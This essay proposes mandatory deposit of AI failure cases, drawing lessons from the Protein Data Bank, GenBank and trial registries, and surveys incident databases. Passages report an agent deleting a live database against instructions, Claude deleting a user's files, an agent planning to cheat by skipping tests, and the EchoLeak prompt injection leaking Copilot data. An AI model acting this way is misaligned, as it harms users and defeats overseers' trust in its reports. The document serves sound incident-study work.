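# What mandatory deposit of AI failure cases could borrow from the Protein Data Bank, GenBank and trial registries

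## What a deposit rule is, and what counts as an AI failure case

A deposit rule requires people who produce a certain kind of scientific result to submit a complete, structured record of it to a shared database. The database keeps the record and gives it a permanent identifier, the accession number, which papers can then cite. The rule needs a gatekeeper who can withhold something the depositor wants until the deposit arrives. A journal can withhold publication, a funder can withhold money, and a regulator can withhold access to the market. Structural biologists, geneticists and clinical trial sponsors all work under deposit rules, but AI developers do not, at least when their systems fail. Some recent laws require developers to report the most serious incidents to an authority, but those reports do not by themselves give other researchers a searchable record.

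### Three databases

The Protein Data Bank holds three-dimensional structures of proteins and nucleic acids. Each record contains the positions of the atoms, the experimental data behind them, and metadata, which is a structured description of the record (date, method, software version and the like). The bank opened in 1971 with seven structures (Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues, 2014, *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource*) and held 253,091 by 6 May 2026, according to its Japanese data centre, PDBj (2026). More than 60,000 scientists have deposited structures they solved (Burley, Berman and colleagues, 2022, *Protein Data Bank*). Biologists, chemists, physicists, computer scientists and teachers use the bank. wwPDB (2026), the international partnership that runs it and sets its deposit rules, counted more than 4.7 billion data accesses in 2025. Its staff curate every entry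 before release, meaning they check, correct and annotate it, and the depositor receives a validation report that scores the structure against agreed quality measures. Most depositors delay public release. RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* lists 85.6% of the 20,974 structures deposited in 2025 as on hold until publication and another 7.0% until a set date. This hold period lets scientists deposit early without revealing their results to rivals.

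GenBank is the American public collection of genetic sequences. A typical record is one unbroken stretch of DNA or RNA with annotations, for instance the span that codes for a protein. The laboratories that did the sequencing deposit it, from small groups that fill in a web form to genome centres that send files in bulk, as the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs GenBank, explains in a handbook chapter, *GenBank* (2002). Depositors here can also ask for a hold period. Anyone may search the collection or download it whole. GenBank belongs to the INSDC, a partnership with the European Nucleotide Archive and the DNA Data Bank of Japan, and NCBI's *GenBank Overview* describes a daily exchange of data among the three, so a laboratory need deposit only once. At the start of 2025 Sayers, Cavanaugh and colleagues, in *GenBank 2025 update*, counted 34 trillion base pairs,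 the letters of the genetic code. The release of 15 October 2026 has about 65.4 trillion in 7.0 billion records, if one adds up the components on the news page that opens with NCBI's *Introducing the dbGaP Study Registration System* (2026). (The headline total there, 60.07 trillion, repeats the August figure from NCBI's *GenBank Release 273.0 is Available!* (2026).)

ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine has run since 2000, covers studies on people. Each record summarises the study's plan, including its purpose, who may take part, where it takes place and whether it is still recruiting. Some records also have tables of results, which give the number of participants who started and finished, the outcomes and the adverse events, according to the registry's older guide page *For Researchers*. The sponsor or the investigator in charge supplies the information. Patients,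 their families, doctors and researchers read the site, which receives more than 113,000 visitors a day, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Report on the ClinicalTrials.gov Modernization Effort* (2024). IntuitionLabs (2026) queried the registry's programming interface on 6 August 2026 and found 597,482 studies. MedDeviceGuide (2026), using the library's own chart for 10 July, reports that 79,112 of 593,334 studies, or about 13%, had posted results. The share is low partly because the total includes studies still under way and observational studies (137,305 in a 2026 count by Herald Business), which US law does not require to post results.

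### Before the result or after it

The Protein Data Bank and GenBank are repositories, which store finished records. If a crystallographer gives up on a protein, neither database records the attempt. ClinicalTrials.gov began as a registry, where a sponsor enters a study before anyone knows the result. Congress added results tables through a 2007 law.

A small audit shows why the order matters. Li and Li (2026), in *Results Reporting and Registry-Linked Publications Among Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation Studies*, examined research on machines that oxygenate a patient's blood outside the body. They treated registering a study, posting its results on the registry and publishing in a journal as separate steps. Of 184 registered studies that had finished at least a year before September 2026, 14 had posted results, and 60 had a link to an article that reported them. Most of the 184 had no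 legal duty to post, so the low count doesn't show how many broke the law. For a designer of deposit rules, the 184 matters because Li and Li could count those studies only from a registry. A repository that held only results would have shown them 14 sets of results and no record of the other 170 studies. Li and Li acknowledge that nobody can tell from a registry how much research was never registered.

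The 184 is a denominator. For AI, the denominator is the total number of tests, uses or trials, including those without failures, and a list of failures is hard to interpret without it. If one chatbot has forty reports and another has four, the first might be worse, or it might have ten times as many users.

Sponsors also seem more willing to register a study than to report its results. NIH's *Submission for OMB Review; 30-Day Comment Request* (2026), a notice on the yearly paperwork of ClinicalTrials.gov, estimates about 7,400 new registrations under the federal regulation and 23,130 that are voluntary or outside it. For first submissions of results, it estimates 7,400 under the regulation and 2,100 outside it. These are planning estimates, and "voluntary" means only that the regulation does not apply (a journal may still require registration). Still, they suggest that sponsors register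 studies for many reasons but report results mostly when a rule requires it.

### Whose record it is

Databases also differ in who decides what changes are made to an entry. In GenBank, the record remains the depositor's. When a bulk file from a genome centre fails the checks, GenBank's annotators ask the centre for a corrected version instead of repairing it themselves. NCBI's reason is that the centre then fixes the error in its own database as well. Staff do correct small errors in some other kinds of bulk file. Among the three INSDC partners, only the database that first prepared an entry may update it.

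RefSeq, also from NCBI, takes the opposite approach. Its editors choose and maintain reference sequences, the versions that other researchers can treat as standard. *NCBI RefSeq* (2025) describes 25 years of this curation and annotation. The collection is correspondingly smaller, with about 646 million records at the end of August 2026 against GenBank's 7 billion in October. The Protein Data Bank falls between the two, since its staff annotate each entry but the structure remains the depositor's claim.

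The choice of whether editors can overrule a depositor's account would be more contentious for AI failures than for genes. Companies have several reasons to play down their own failures, while laboratories have little reason to misdescribe their own sequences. In an archive like GenBank, the company's account would stand. If editors could overrule it, someone would have to employ them and decide what evidence they need to do so.

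### What counts as a failure

An AI failure case is one documented occasion, in use or in testing, when an AI system did something its developer or user did not want. This definition covers three kinds of event. An incident in use is a failure that harmed someone or something after the system's release. A failure found in testing is one that the developer or an outside tester finds by probing the system, and it usually harms nobody. A near miss is a failure that could foreseeably have caused harm but did not, perhaps because a person stepped in.

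Test failures, failures in use and near misses differ as much in the evidence behind them as in the harm they do. A tester has the full log, can run the same input again and knows how many attempts went well, so can easily calculate a failure rate. The developer may never hear of a failure in use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Structural biology has no parallel to failures the developer never hears of, because a depositor always knows that the structure exists. The same paper notes that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

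A deposit rule that covers AI "incidents" would need to specify what counts as one, because the main definitions disagree. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a definition that many policymakers borrow. It requires that the AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which for health means death or serious harm.

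Suppose that a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. The wording of the three definitions, as Sidhu and colleagues quote them, seems to give these answers:

| What happens next | AI Incident Database | OECD "incident" | EU AI Act "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient dies | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The patient feels sick for an afternoon | Counts | Counts | Probably does not count |
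| A pharmacist notices and corrects the dose | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| The developer's testers find the error before release | Probably does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

The software makes the same mistake in all four rows. Whether it counts as an incident depends on luck and the alertness of a pharmacist, which is reasonable for assigning liability but much less so for learning how the system fails. The bottom row is the biggest problem for a deposit rule based on "incidents", because such a rule would exclude the cases with the best evidence.

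Two further definitions are unsuitable for a deposit rule for other reasons. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. One clause also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even when no harm follows. But the clause excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, although the same behaviour would count in ordinary operation. New York has since adopted the same definition. The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, includes potential harm but requires that the event "becomes public". That requirement would defeat the purpose of a deposit rule, which is to bring out events the public has not heard of.

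A deposit rule also has to define a single case, which is harder for AI failures than for protein structures or trials. If a flawed model recommends the wrong dose in 300 hospitals, Sidhu and colleagues regard it as an open problem whether that makes one incident or many, and the OECD's wording, which allows for a "series of events", does not settle it. Counting each occasion as a case seems safer, because a database can later group records under a common cause but cannot recover the details of 300 occasions from one summary. The drawback is that there could be far more records to handle, since a widely used system can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it.

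### Five questions

Templates for reporting AI incidents exist, including one by Sidhu and colleagues, but no published proposal appears to model the deposit of AI failures on the Protein Data Bank, GenBank and the trial registries. The comparison therefore has to start with how each of the three has worked in its own field, and it covers five questions.

A deposit rule for AI failures raises five questions. The first is which facts a record must contain before a stranger can use it, and whether an AI developer can supply them without exposing users' private conversations or a method of attack. The second is who could enforce the rule. Journals could demand an accession number because scientists need to publish, but it is far from clear who holds that kind of power over an AI company. The third is how to handle versions, since a developer may alter or withdraw the model that failed, whereas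 the organism behind a GenBank entry stays the same even if the entry changes. The fourth is how many hours depositors would spend and how much it would cost to employ people to check the records. The fifth is whether compulsory deposit improved research in the fields that adopted it or only made more of it visible.

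## What existing collections of AI failures contain

Researchers have collected AI failures for years without a rule requiring developers to submit them. Four public collections show what can be gathered this way, and all of them depend on what somebody has already made public. The AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC Repository cover AI in general. The fourth covers AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built.

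| Collection | Where records come from | What one record stands for | Who edits | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News, court filings, official notices | One harmful or nearly harmful event | Two named editors | Incident numbers up to 1697 (September 2026) |
| OECD monitor | News articles | A group of articles about one event | Language models | About 18,935 (November 2026) |
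| AIAAIC Repository | Public sources and submissions | An incident or a controversy | People, by hand | Over 1,000 (undated, probably old) |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 channels, from security advisories to the press | One event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | One curator and one reviewer | 487 (September 2026) |

### Editing by hand and by machine

Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. Its editors write a short account of each event, called an incident, and attach every source document about it, called a report. In their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), Atherton and McGregor ask for a description of about 500 characters, plus fields such as the date, the developer, the harmed party and the system. Editors can list a later event as a "variant" of an earlier incident if the same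 system fails in much the same way and does similar harm.

The AI Incident Database has more than doubled in two years. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted over 750 incidents in September 2024. By 19 September 2026, the database's home page showed incident 1697 and report 7977, although the true totals may be a little lower because editors retire the numbers of duplicates. The database is also growing faster. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new incidents in the three months to January 2026 and 148 from May to July.

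That rise is weak evidence of how often AI fails, since many of the new entries describe old events, as Atherton points out. In September 2026, for example, the editors added a case that local television had reported in October 2022, in which a Kansas police lieutenant used a licence-plate reader system to stalk his wife. The pace also depends heavily on one person. The AI Incident Database's *About* page names two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous contributors combined.

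The OECD uses software instead of editors. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and about 1,000 groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and the group gets the most common classification. Another model writes the title, summary and labels from three of the articles. The software adds new articles to an event for four days. An article published later is likely to appear as a separate event.

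The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards on 10 November 2026, roughly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total. But many of them are not AI failures. That day's entries included a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a story about Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. Records of the same event can also conflict. On 30 October the monitor added two records about a $6.3 billion theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. One describes hackers who used AI to find weaknesses and launder the money, while the other attributes the theft to human hackers with no AI involvement. Anyone counting AI-enabled thefts would have to check the articles to find out which is right.

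AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It accepts controversies as well as incidents and covers algorithms and automation along with AI. The repository's own description, which beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* reproduces without a date, gives a total of "1,000+" entries. Its records seem less detailed than the AI Incident Database's. A 2022 comparison, *Why We Need to Know More*, lists start and end dates among that database's fields but only a year among AIAAIC's.

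### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry has a narrower scope and stricter rules of evidence. Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidate records by searching 17 source channels, including the older incident databases, security advisories, disclosures by vendors and independent researchers, academic demonstrations, the press and court records. To find duplicates, they looked for candidates that shared an identifier, source or quotation, or had similar titles, and a curator checked every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

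Every record needs a source that the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. The team kept 52 leads out of the registry because the leads lacked this support. A quotation proves only that somebody made a claim, not that the claim is true, and the team did not try to reproduce the failures.

When a source doesn't give a detail, the curator marks the field as unknown instead of guessing. Whether the agent's safeguards held is unknown in 390 of the 487 records, and the agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487. That access largely determines how much damage an agent could do, and the company that set the agent up would presumably know what access it had.

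One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person reviewed all 487 records. The reviewer could see the first labels, so the review could catch mistakes but could not show whether two people working separately would agree. Kumar and colleagues therefore report no agreement statistics. They also declare a conflict of interest, because all five work for Anaconda, which sells security products for AI agents. Such a company gains if agents look dangerous, though the paper's main finding is a warning against using its counts to make them look that way.

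### How a case comes to light

Two cases from 2025 show the distinction behind that finding. In July a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. In June researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. Kumar and colleagues record realised harm in the Replit case and only a demonstrated capability in the Copilot case, which is known as EchoLeak. Across the registry, the split follows the route by which the case became public:

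| Route to publication | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All records | 487 | 184 |

Harm appears in 179 of the 202 field and safety-failure records (89%) but in only 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations (2%). The overall figure of 38% therefore mostly reflects how many records came through each route. If security researchers had published twice as many vulnerabilities, and harm had been just as rare among them, that figure would have dropped to about 27% with no change in how agents behaved.

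The result is partly built into the categories, since the point of responsible disclosure is to report a weakness before anyone exploits it. It still matters because the mix can create patterns that look like facts about AI. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, harm occurred in 8% of cases with simple assistants and 54% of cases with fully autonomous agents. It would be natural to conclude that autonomy is dangerous, and perhaps it is. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every group had the same mix of routes, assistants came out at 42% and fully autonomous agents at 45%. (Some of the groups are tiny, so these figures are rough too.)

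One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and excluding it raises the share with harm from 24% to 31%.

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where a news-based collection can be compared with compulsory reports. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report a collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to 0.20 at most.

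Abraham and colleagues also used each source separately to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed on 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Differences in scope probably explain some of the disagreement, since the database also includes crashes in other states and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. But McGregor, who co-wrote the paper, founded the database and has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

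In their guide, Atherton and McGregor warn of other biases. They expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent harms inside private organisations. A lack of records for a country or industry doesn't mean that nothing went wrong there.

### What news reports leave out

Engineers may learn very little even from a case that reaches a collection. In November 2026 the OECD monitor listed an incident in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, deleted a law professor's lecture notes and syllabus during a routine editing task. The record has a two-sentence summary, a set of labels and a paragraph explaining why the event counts as an incident. It leaves out the professor's instruction, the commands Claude ran and the version of Claude. Without these details it is hard to tell whether the model misread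 the request, a tool malfunctioned or the instruction was ambiguous.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) attributes such gaps to the collections' sources. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor take their incidents from news articles, while the developer or the company running the system holds the logs. Because the logs can contain private user data and trade secrets, companies seldom volunteer them.

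In EchoLeak, one of their examples, hidden instructions in an email led Copilot to reveal private information, according to public advisories. To work out why Copilot obeyed, an investigator would need the email itself, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning trace (the text a model produces as it works towards an answer). To judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, the investigator would also need documentation of the defences before and after it.

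Developers can often find this material easily. Ezell and colleagues note that a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which staff can use to find the logs. But the logs may have been deleted by the time a journalist hears of a failure. In 2025, Anthropic's default was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days.

Version numbers are often missing because public accounts tend to use brand names. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to assume that a product named in a 2022 record is technically the same as one with that name in 2026. Ten failures of "ChatGPT" recorded over four years may involve ten different systems.

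Missing evidence also makes incidents hard to classify. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes (taxonomies), including one for types of harm and another for technical causes. Sidhu and colleagues found that none had been applied to the whole database. One reason is that the database deliberately has no official taxonomy, because its founders assumed that reasonable people would classify the same incident differently. Classifying more than a thousand incidents by hand would also take a lot of work for an organisation with two incident editors. And a taxonomy of causes needs facts that the reports may not contain. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle. In the first, another car braked unexpectedly, and in the second, the system misread a stop sign. A scheme that records too little context could classify both as collisions with the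 same cause.

Software has since filled part of the gap. Abraham and colleagues report that a language-model tool had classified all 1,200 incidents in the database by October 2025, using two MIT taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues' finding therefore seems to hold only for labels people assigned. The MIT AI Risk Repository publishes machine classifications of the incidents with a confidence rating. These classifications make the database easier to search, but they are based on the same news reports a human editor would read, so they add no evidence about the causes.

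### Failures found in testing

Failures in testing usually leave better evidence, but the general collections mostly leave them out. The AI Incident Database initially drew on the first three pages of Google results for chosen keywords and excluded cases that were hypothetical, academic or harmless. Its current guide normally excludes benchmark failures, errors that stay inside testing and demonstrations of a security weakness that nobody has exploited. It also excludes some near misses. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event counts, but if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually does not. These rules are sensible for a history of harm but less helpful for studying safeguards, because a safeguard that works tends to keep the event out of the database.

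The Agent Incident Registry does include such cases, and disclosures and demonstrations make up 59% of it. Each record contains a link and a short quotation but not the transcript of what the agent did. Kumar and colleagues leave out new attack code so that attackers can't use the registry as a manual.

Public benchmarks share tests that anyone can run on a model. AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases for agents, and InjecAgent contains 1,054 cases. A test case becomes a failure case only when a model fails it and somebody saves the output. The saved output needs to include more than the score. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation at OpenAI in which an agent planned to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. The plan was visible in the agent's reasoning trace, but someone who saw only the final result could have mistaken the cheating for success.

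Kumar and colleagues compared InjecAgent with their registry to see what the benchmark misses. Every InjecAgent case hides an attacker's instruction in a tool's response to the agent. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as agents that ran destructive commands or published something unasked, and InjecAgent tests for none of these. A biased collection works well for this purpose because a few well-documented cases are enough to show a gap in a test suite, regardless of how common the failure is.

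### Why companies have not contributed

McGregor intended the AI Incident Database to be one part of a network in which companies and governments would share their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (June 2026) wrote that this network "has not materialized in the way we hoped" and tried to explain why.

For companies, McGregor's explanation is legal. A person who sues over a defective product has to establish a harm, and an incident record is a written account of one. The plaintiff's lawyers may be able to obtain the record through discovery, and it is more useful to them if it is honest and detailed about the cause. McGregor thinks the risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the outcome. Many companies do collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues",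 such as bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

Governments have long experience with sharing security vulnerabilities, which most people regard as good for both companies and the public. Collecting records of harm is politically harder because it may expose powerful companies to lawsuits, and those companies can be expected to resist. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and broaden the collection later.

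McGregor bases this account on conversations and eight years of running the database, not on a survey of companies, so it is not enough to determine how much legal risk matters compared with, say, embarrassment or the cost of the work. The Agent Incident Registry is consistent with the point about security, since responsible disclosures are its largest group, at 199 of 487 records. But outside researchers found many of the disclosed weaknesses, so the number is not evidence that companies readily report on themselves.

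McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That could make each company's products safer, but its competitors and outside researchers would learn nothing from it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides for a US government workshop, goes further, suggesting a mandatory repository under federal oversight. It also suggests a channel for reports with the names removed, so that engineers could describe failures without fear of reprisal. Removing names would probably protect the engineer better than the company, because a detailed account of a failure will often reveal which product failed.

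## How deposit became compulsory in three sciences

The Protein Data Bank also relied on voluntary deposits at first. When a journal published a structure, the bank's staff wrote to or telephoned its authors to ask for the coordinates, which are the positions of the atoms. Helen Berman, one of the founders, recalls in *The Protein Data Bank* (2008) that the field was small enough for the staff to know nearly everyone in it. Depositing was laborious because crystallographers mailed their data on magnetic tape or on punched cards, with one card for each atom, and even a small protein such as myoglobin took more than 1,000 cards. By January 1976, the bank had 23 structures.

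### The 1989 compromise

Structures became much easier to solve in the 1980s, and other biologists began to want them. Some crystallographers argued that journals should refuse to publish a structure unless its authors deposited the coordinates. *The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020) reports that Richard Dickerson wrote to colleagues and journals to argue for this, and that Fred Richards circulated a petition that almost 200 colleagues signed. Several committees then spent a few years debating the details, especially the timing.

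The International Union of Crystallography (IUCr) said in its *Policy on Publication and the Deposition of Data from Crystallographic Studies* (1989) that authors who published a structure should deposit both the coordinates and the experimental data. For a crystal, the experimental data are the structure factors, numbers that crystallographers derive from the way the crystal scatters X-rays. Other researchers need them to check the coordinates properly.

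The union made large concessions to get this far. Authors could keep their coordinates closed for up to a year after publication and their experimental data for up to four. Those who had traced only the overall path of a protein chain could deposit coordinates for just one atom per unit of the chain, and papers purely about methods were exempt. The union accepted that early results might be wrong in detail and that investigators should have time to finish their analysis. But it did not let them withhold data indefinitely, because the data might be lost forever.

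To enforce deposit, the union relied on one required sentence in each paper stating that the authors had deposited the data. It had no power over most journals and could only urge them to adopt the policy.

Most major journals came to require deposit. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences, an American funder, made its grants conditional on sharing structures. Its parent body, the National Institutes of Health, adopted the International Union of Crystallography's policy for grants in 1992 (NIH, 1999). In *Deposition and release of macromolecular structural data* (1999), Baker and Saenger, who held senior posts in the union, wrote that few journals had required any deposit before 1989 and that almost all now required coordinates.

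Some journals, however, never checked for deposits. In *Making protein structure coordinates available*, Wlodawer reported that *Cell*, *Nature*, *Nature Structural Biology* and *Biochemistry* had published papers without deposited coordinates. Wlodawer wrote to all four. The editors of *Nature Structural Biology* and *Biochemistry* replied and the missing coordinates arrived, but *Cell* and *Nature* did not answer. Wlodawer proposed that journals reject new papers from anyone who had previously published there without depositing coordinates.

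### Ending the one-year hold

Wlodawer and five other scientists then opposed the one-year hold itself. They argued in *Immediate Release of Crystallographic Data* (Bloom, Wlodawer and colleagues, 1998) that it had made sense when a structure took years to solve. By 1998 a laboratory could often solve one in less than a year. Wlodawer estimated in his *Open letter* to the union that 45% of new structures were unavailable when the papers about them came out.

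That year, *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* ran editorials on the deposit and release of coordinates as a condition of accepting a paper, according to the Protein Data Bank's newsletter (1999). In July the bank also added a "release on publication" option to its deposit software.

Joel Sussman, then head of the bank, reported in *Protein Data Bank Deposits* (1998) that a year earlier, depositors had asked for a one-year hold on more than 75% of new entries. Since July, they had asked for a hold on fewer than 22% of the 813 entries submitted through the new software. Sussman called the drop an enormous tribute to the journals and the bank.

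The true change was probably smaller. Sussman did not count "release on publication" as a hold, so some of the drop may come from depositors who only wanted to keep a structure closed until their paper appeared. The starting figure is also hard to reconcile with the January letter, which Sussman co-signed. The letter mentions a recent fall in holds and says that nearly half of entries were not open immediately, so the decline may have begun before the journals changed their rules. Even so, a fall from about half to 22% in a few months would be large, and an appeal to good manners had not achieved it in the previous nine years.

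Many crystallographers opposed ending the hold on data release. Baker and Saenger cite a poll by *Nature Structural Biology* in which 33% wanted to keep it, and their own consultations suggested an even split. Their main worry was that without the hold, industrial researchers might stop publishing structures or choose journals that did not require deposit. They thought a complete database with short delays was arguably worth more than an incomplete one with none. They recommended immediate release as the normal practice, with an optional delay of six months for coordinates and a year for experimental data. They also wanted journals to confirm that the data had arrived before finally accepting a paper. The union adopted their recommendations with minor changes in its *Guidelines for the deposition and release of macromolecular coordinate and experimental data* (2000).

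Funders allowed less delay. In January 1999 NIH ended the one-year hold on coordinates for its grantees. NIGMS went further with the research centres it paid to solve structures under its Protein Structure Initiative. Its *Policy on Release of Structures* required them to deposit each structure within four weeks of completing it, for immediate release.

The NIGMS four-week rule covered only one programme, but it applied even to structures that nobody wrote up. The four weeks began when the centre finished the structure, whereas a journal can require deposit only when there is a paper.

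wwPDB has since closed part of this gap for everyone. In 1989 the one-year hold started at publication. Under the current rules, in wwPDB's *Instructions to Journals*, it starts at deposit, and it applies even if the paper has not appeared. An author who deposits a structure and then abandons the paper can't keep it closed indefinitely.

### Experimental data, nineteen years later

The 1989 policy covered experimental data as well as coordinates, but in practice authors could choose whether to deposit the data. Jiang, Abola and Sussman (1999), in *Deposition of structure factors at the Protein Data Bank*, found that the share of crystal structures deposited with experimental data rose from 25% in 1994 to 63% in 1997, then fell to 54% in the first eleven months of 1998. They credited part of the rise to software that let depositors upload the files through a website. They also noticed that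 crystallographers often used the bank to retrieve their own data that they had misplaced in the laboratory.

The union began to enforce the requirement in its own journals in 2000. wwPDB made it compulsory for every new entry from 1 February 2008, according to wwPDB (2007). These figures show how deposit changed for crystal structures and for structures that researchers solve by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures how atomic nuclei behave in a magnetic field:

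| Period | Crystal structures with experimental data | NMR structures with experimental data |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25% | No figure |
| 1997 | 63% | No figure |
| First half of 2007 | 93.7% | 34.7% |
| 2011–2013 | 99.8% | No figure |

The 2007 figures come from RCSB PDB's *Depositing NMR Structures with ADIT-NMR*, and the last figure comes from *Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* (Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues, 2013).

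For crystal structures, the 2008 rule can explain only about the last six percentage points of the increase in deposit. Better software, the union's journals and changing habits had produced the rest, and the figures don't separate their effects. The rule could make a much larger difference for NMR, where two in three depositors were still leaving out the data. In December 2010, wwPDB extended the rule to another type of NMR measurement (wwPDB 2010).

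By this stage journals asked for an accession number, so the Protein Data Bank could insist on complete data before accepting an entry. Doing so in 1976 would have been unwise, because the bank needed depositors more than they needed it.

### The dispute over deposit before peer review

Journals still differed over when authors had to deposit. Referees need the Protein Data Bank's validation report to judge a structure, and the bank cannot produce one until it has the data, so a deposit made just before publication meets the deposit requirement but comes too late to help the referees.

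Joosten and colleagues compared the deposit dates of 69,026 Protein Data Bank entries with the editorial dates of the papers that described them. In 2012, authors deposited after acceptance for only 3.4% of papers. However, among that year's structures with a known submission date, authors deposited about a third after submitting the paper. A quarter of the deposits between submission and acceptance came in the last six days before acceptance. Joosten and colleagues suspect that editors were withholding formal acceptance until the authors deposited.

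The most prestigious journals tended to be the most lenient. From 2000 to 2012, authors deposited between submission and acceptance for 69% of the papers in *Nature* and 66% of those in *Cell*. The figure for *Proteins* was 5%, from a sample of only 166 papers. *Proteins* explicitly told authors to deposit "at the time of manuscript submission", while other journals were vaguer about the timing.

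Authors had a reason to wait, because a new entry in the bank's public list could alert a rival, who might then rush out a competing paper. Joosten and colleagues thought this fear was legitimate and implied that a rival had done this to them. Depositors could already hide the sequence of an unreleased protein, and about two thirds of those with unreleased entries did so. Joosten and colleagues suggested letting them hide the title as well.

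wwPDB's leaders agreed. In Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues (2013), *Comment on Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review*, they promised the option in the new deposit software due in early 2014. They had already written to the main journals in 2010 to ask that authors submit validation reports with their manuscripts. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, which published more structure papers than any other journal, made this compulsory in 2012. wwPDB now recommends the same policy to all journals.

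Both sides of this exchange chose to find and hide the detail that frightened authors rather than delay deposit. A similar approach might suit an AI company that is willing to deposit a failure promptly but does not want the record's title to reveal an unfixed weakness.

### GenBank and the editors

At first, GenBank's staff read journals, found the printed DNA sequences and typed them into a computer themselves. *Electronic Data Publishing in GenBank* (Cinkosky, Fickett and colleagues, 1992) describes how this method failed as sequencing got faster. In 1984, a sequence took more than a year on average to get from journal to database. Some sequences never got there, because journals were short of space and authors left out stretches of DNA that seemed uninteresting.

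The staff asked journal editors to require submission to the database before publication, and many agreed, partly because they wanted to stop filling pages with long strings of letters. Within a year, a significant share of the data was arriving electronically before the article came out. By 1990 the average delay had fallen to two weeks, although the staff were handling ten times as much data as in 1984. By 1992 about 95% of the data came directly from researchers.

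Editors deserve only part of the credit for this, since GenBank had also rebuilt its database and given researchers free software for preparing submissions. But journals, unusually, saved money by enforcing the rule, because requiring submission to GenBank freed pages. Editors who pressed crystallographers for coordinates met resistance and had no such saving to gain.

GenBank also avoided the long dispute over holds. NCBI releases a held sequence once the article appears, whereas the crystallographers' 1989 hold began at publication.

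### Release within a day

The Human Genome Project, the international public effort to sequence human DNA, required researchers to release data much faster. In 1992 its two American funders, NIH and the Department of Energy, gave them six months to deposit new maps and sequences. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the project's leaders replaced this deadline with daily release, long before any paper was published. The rule became known as the Bermuda Principles.

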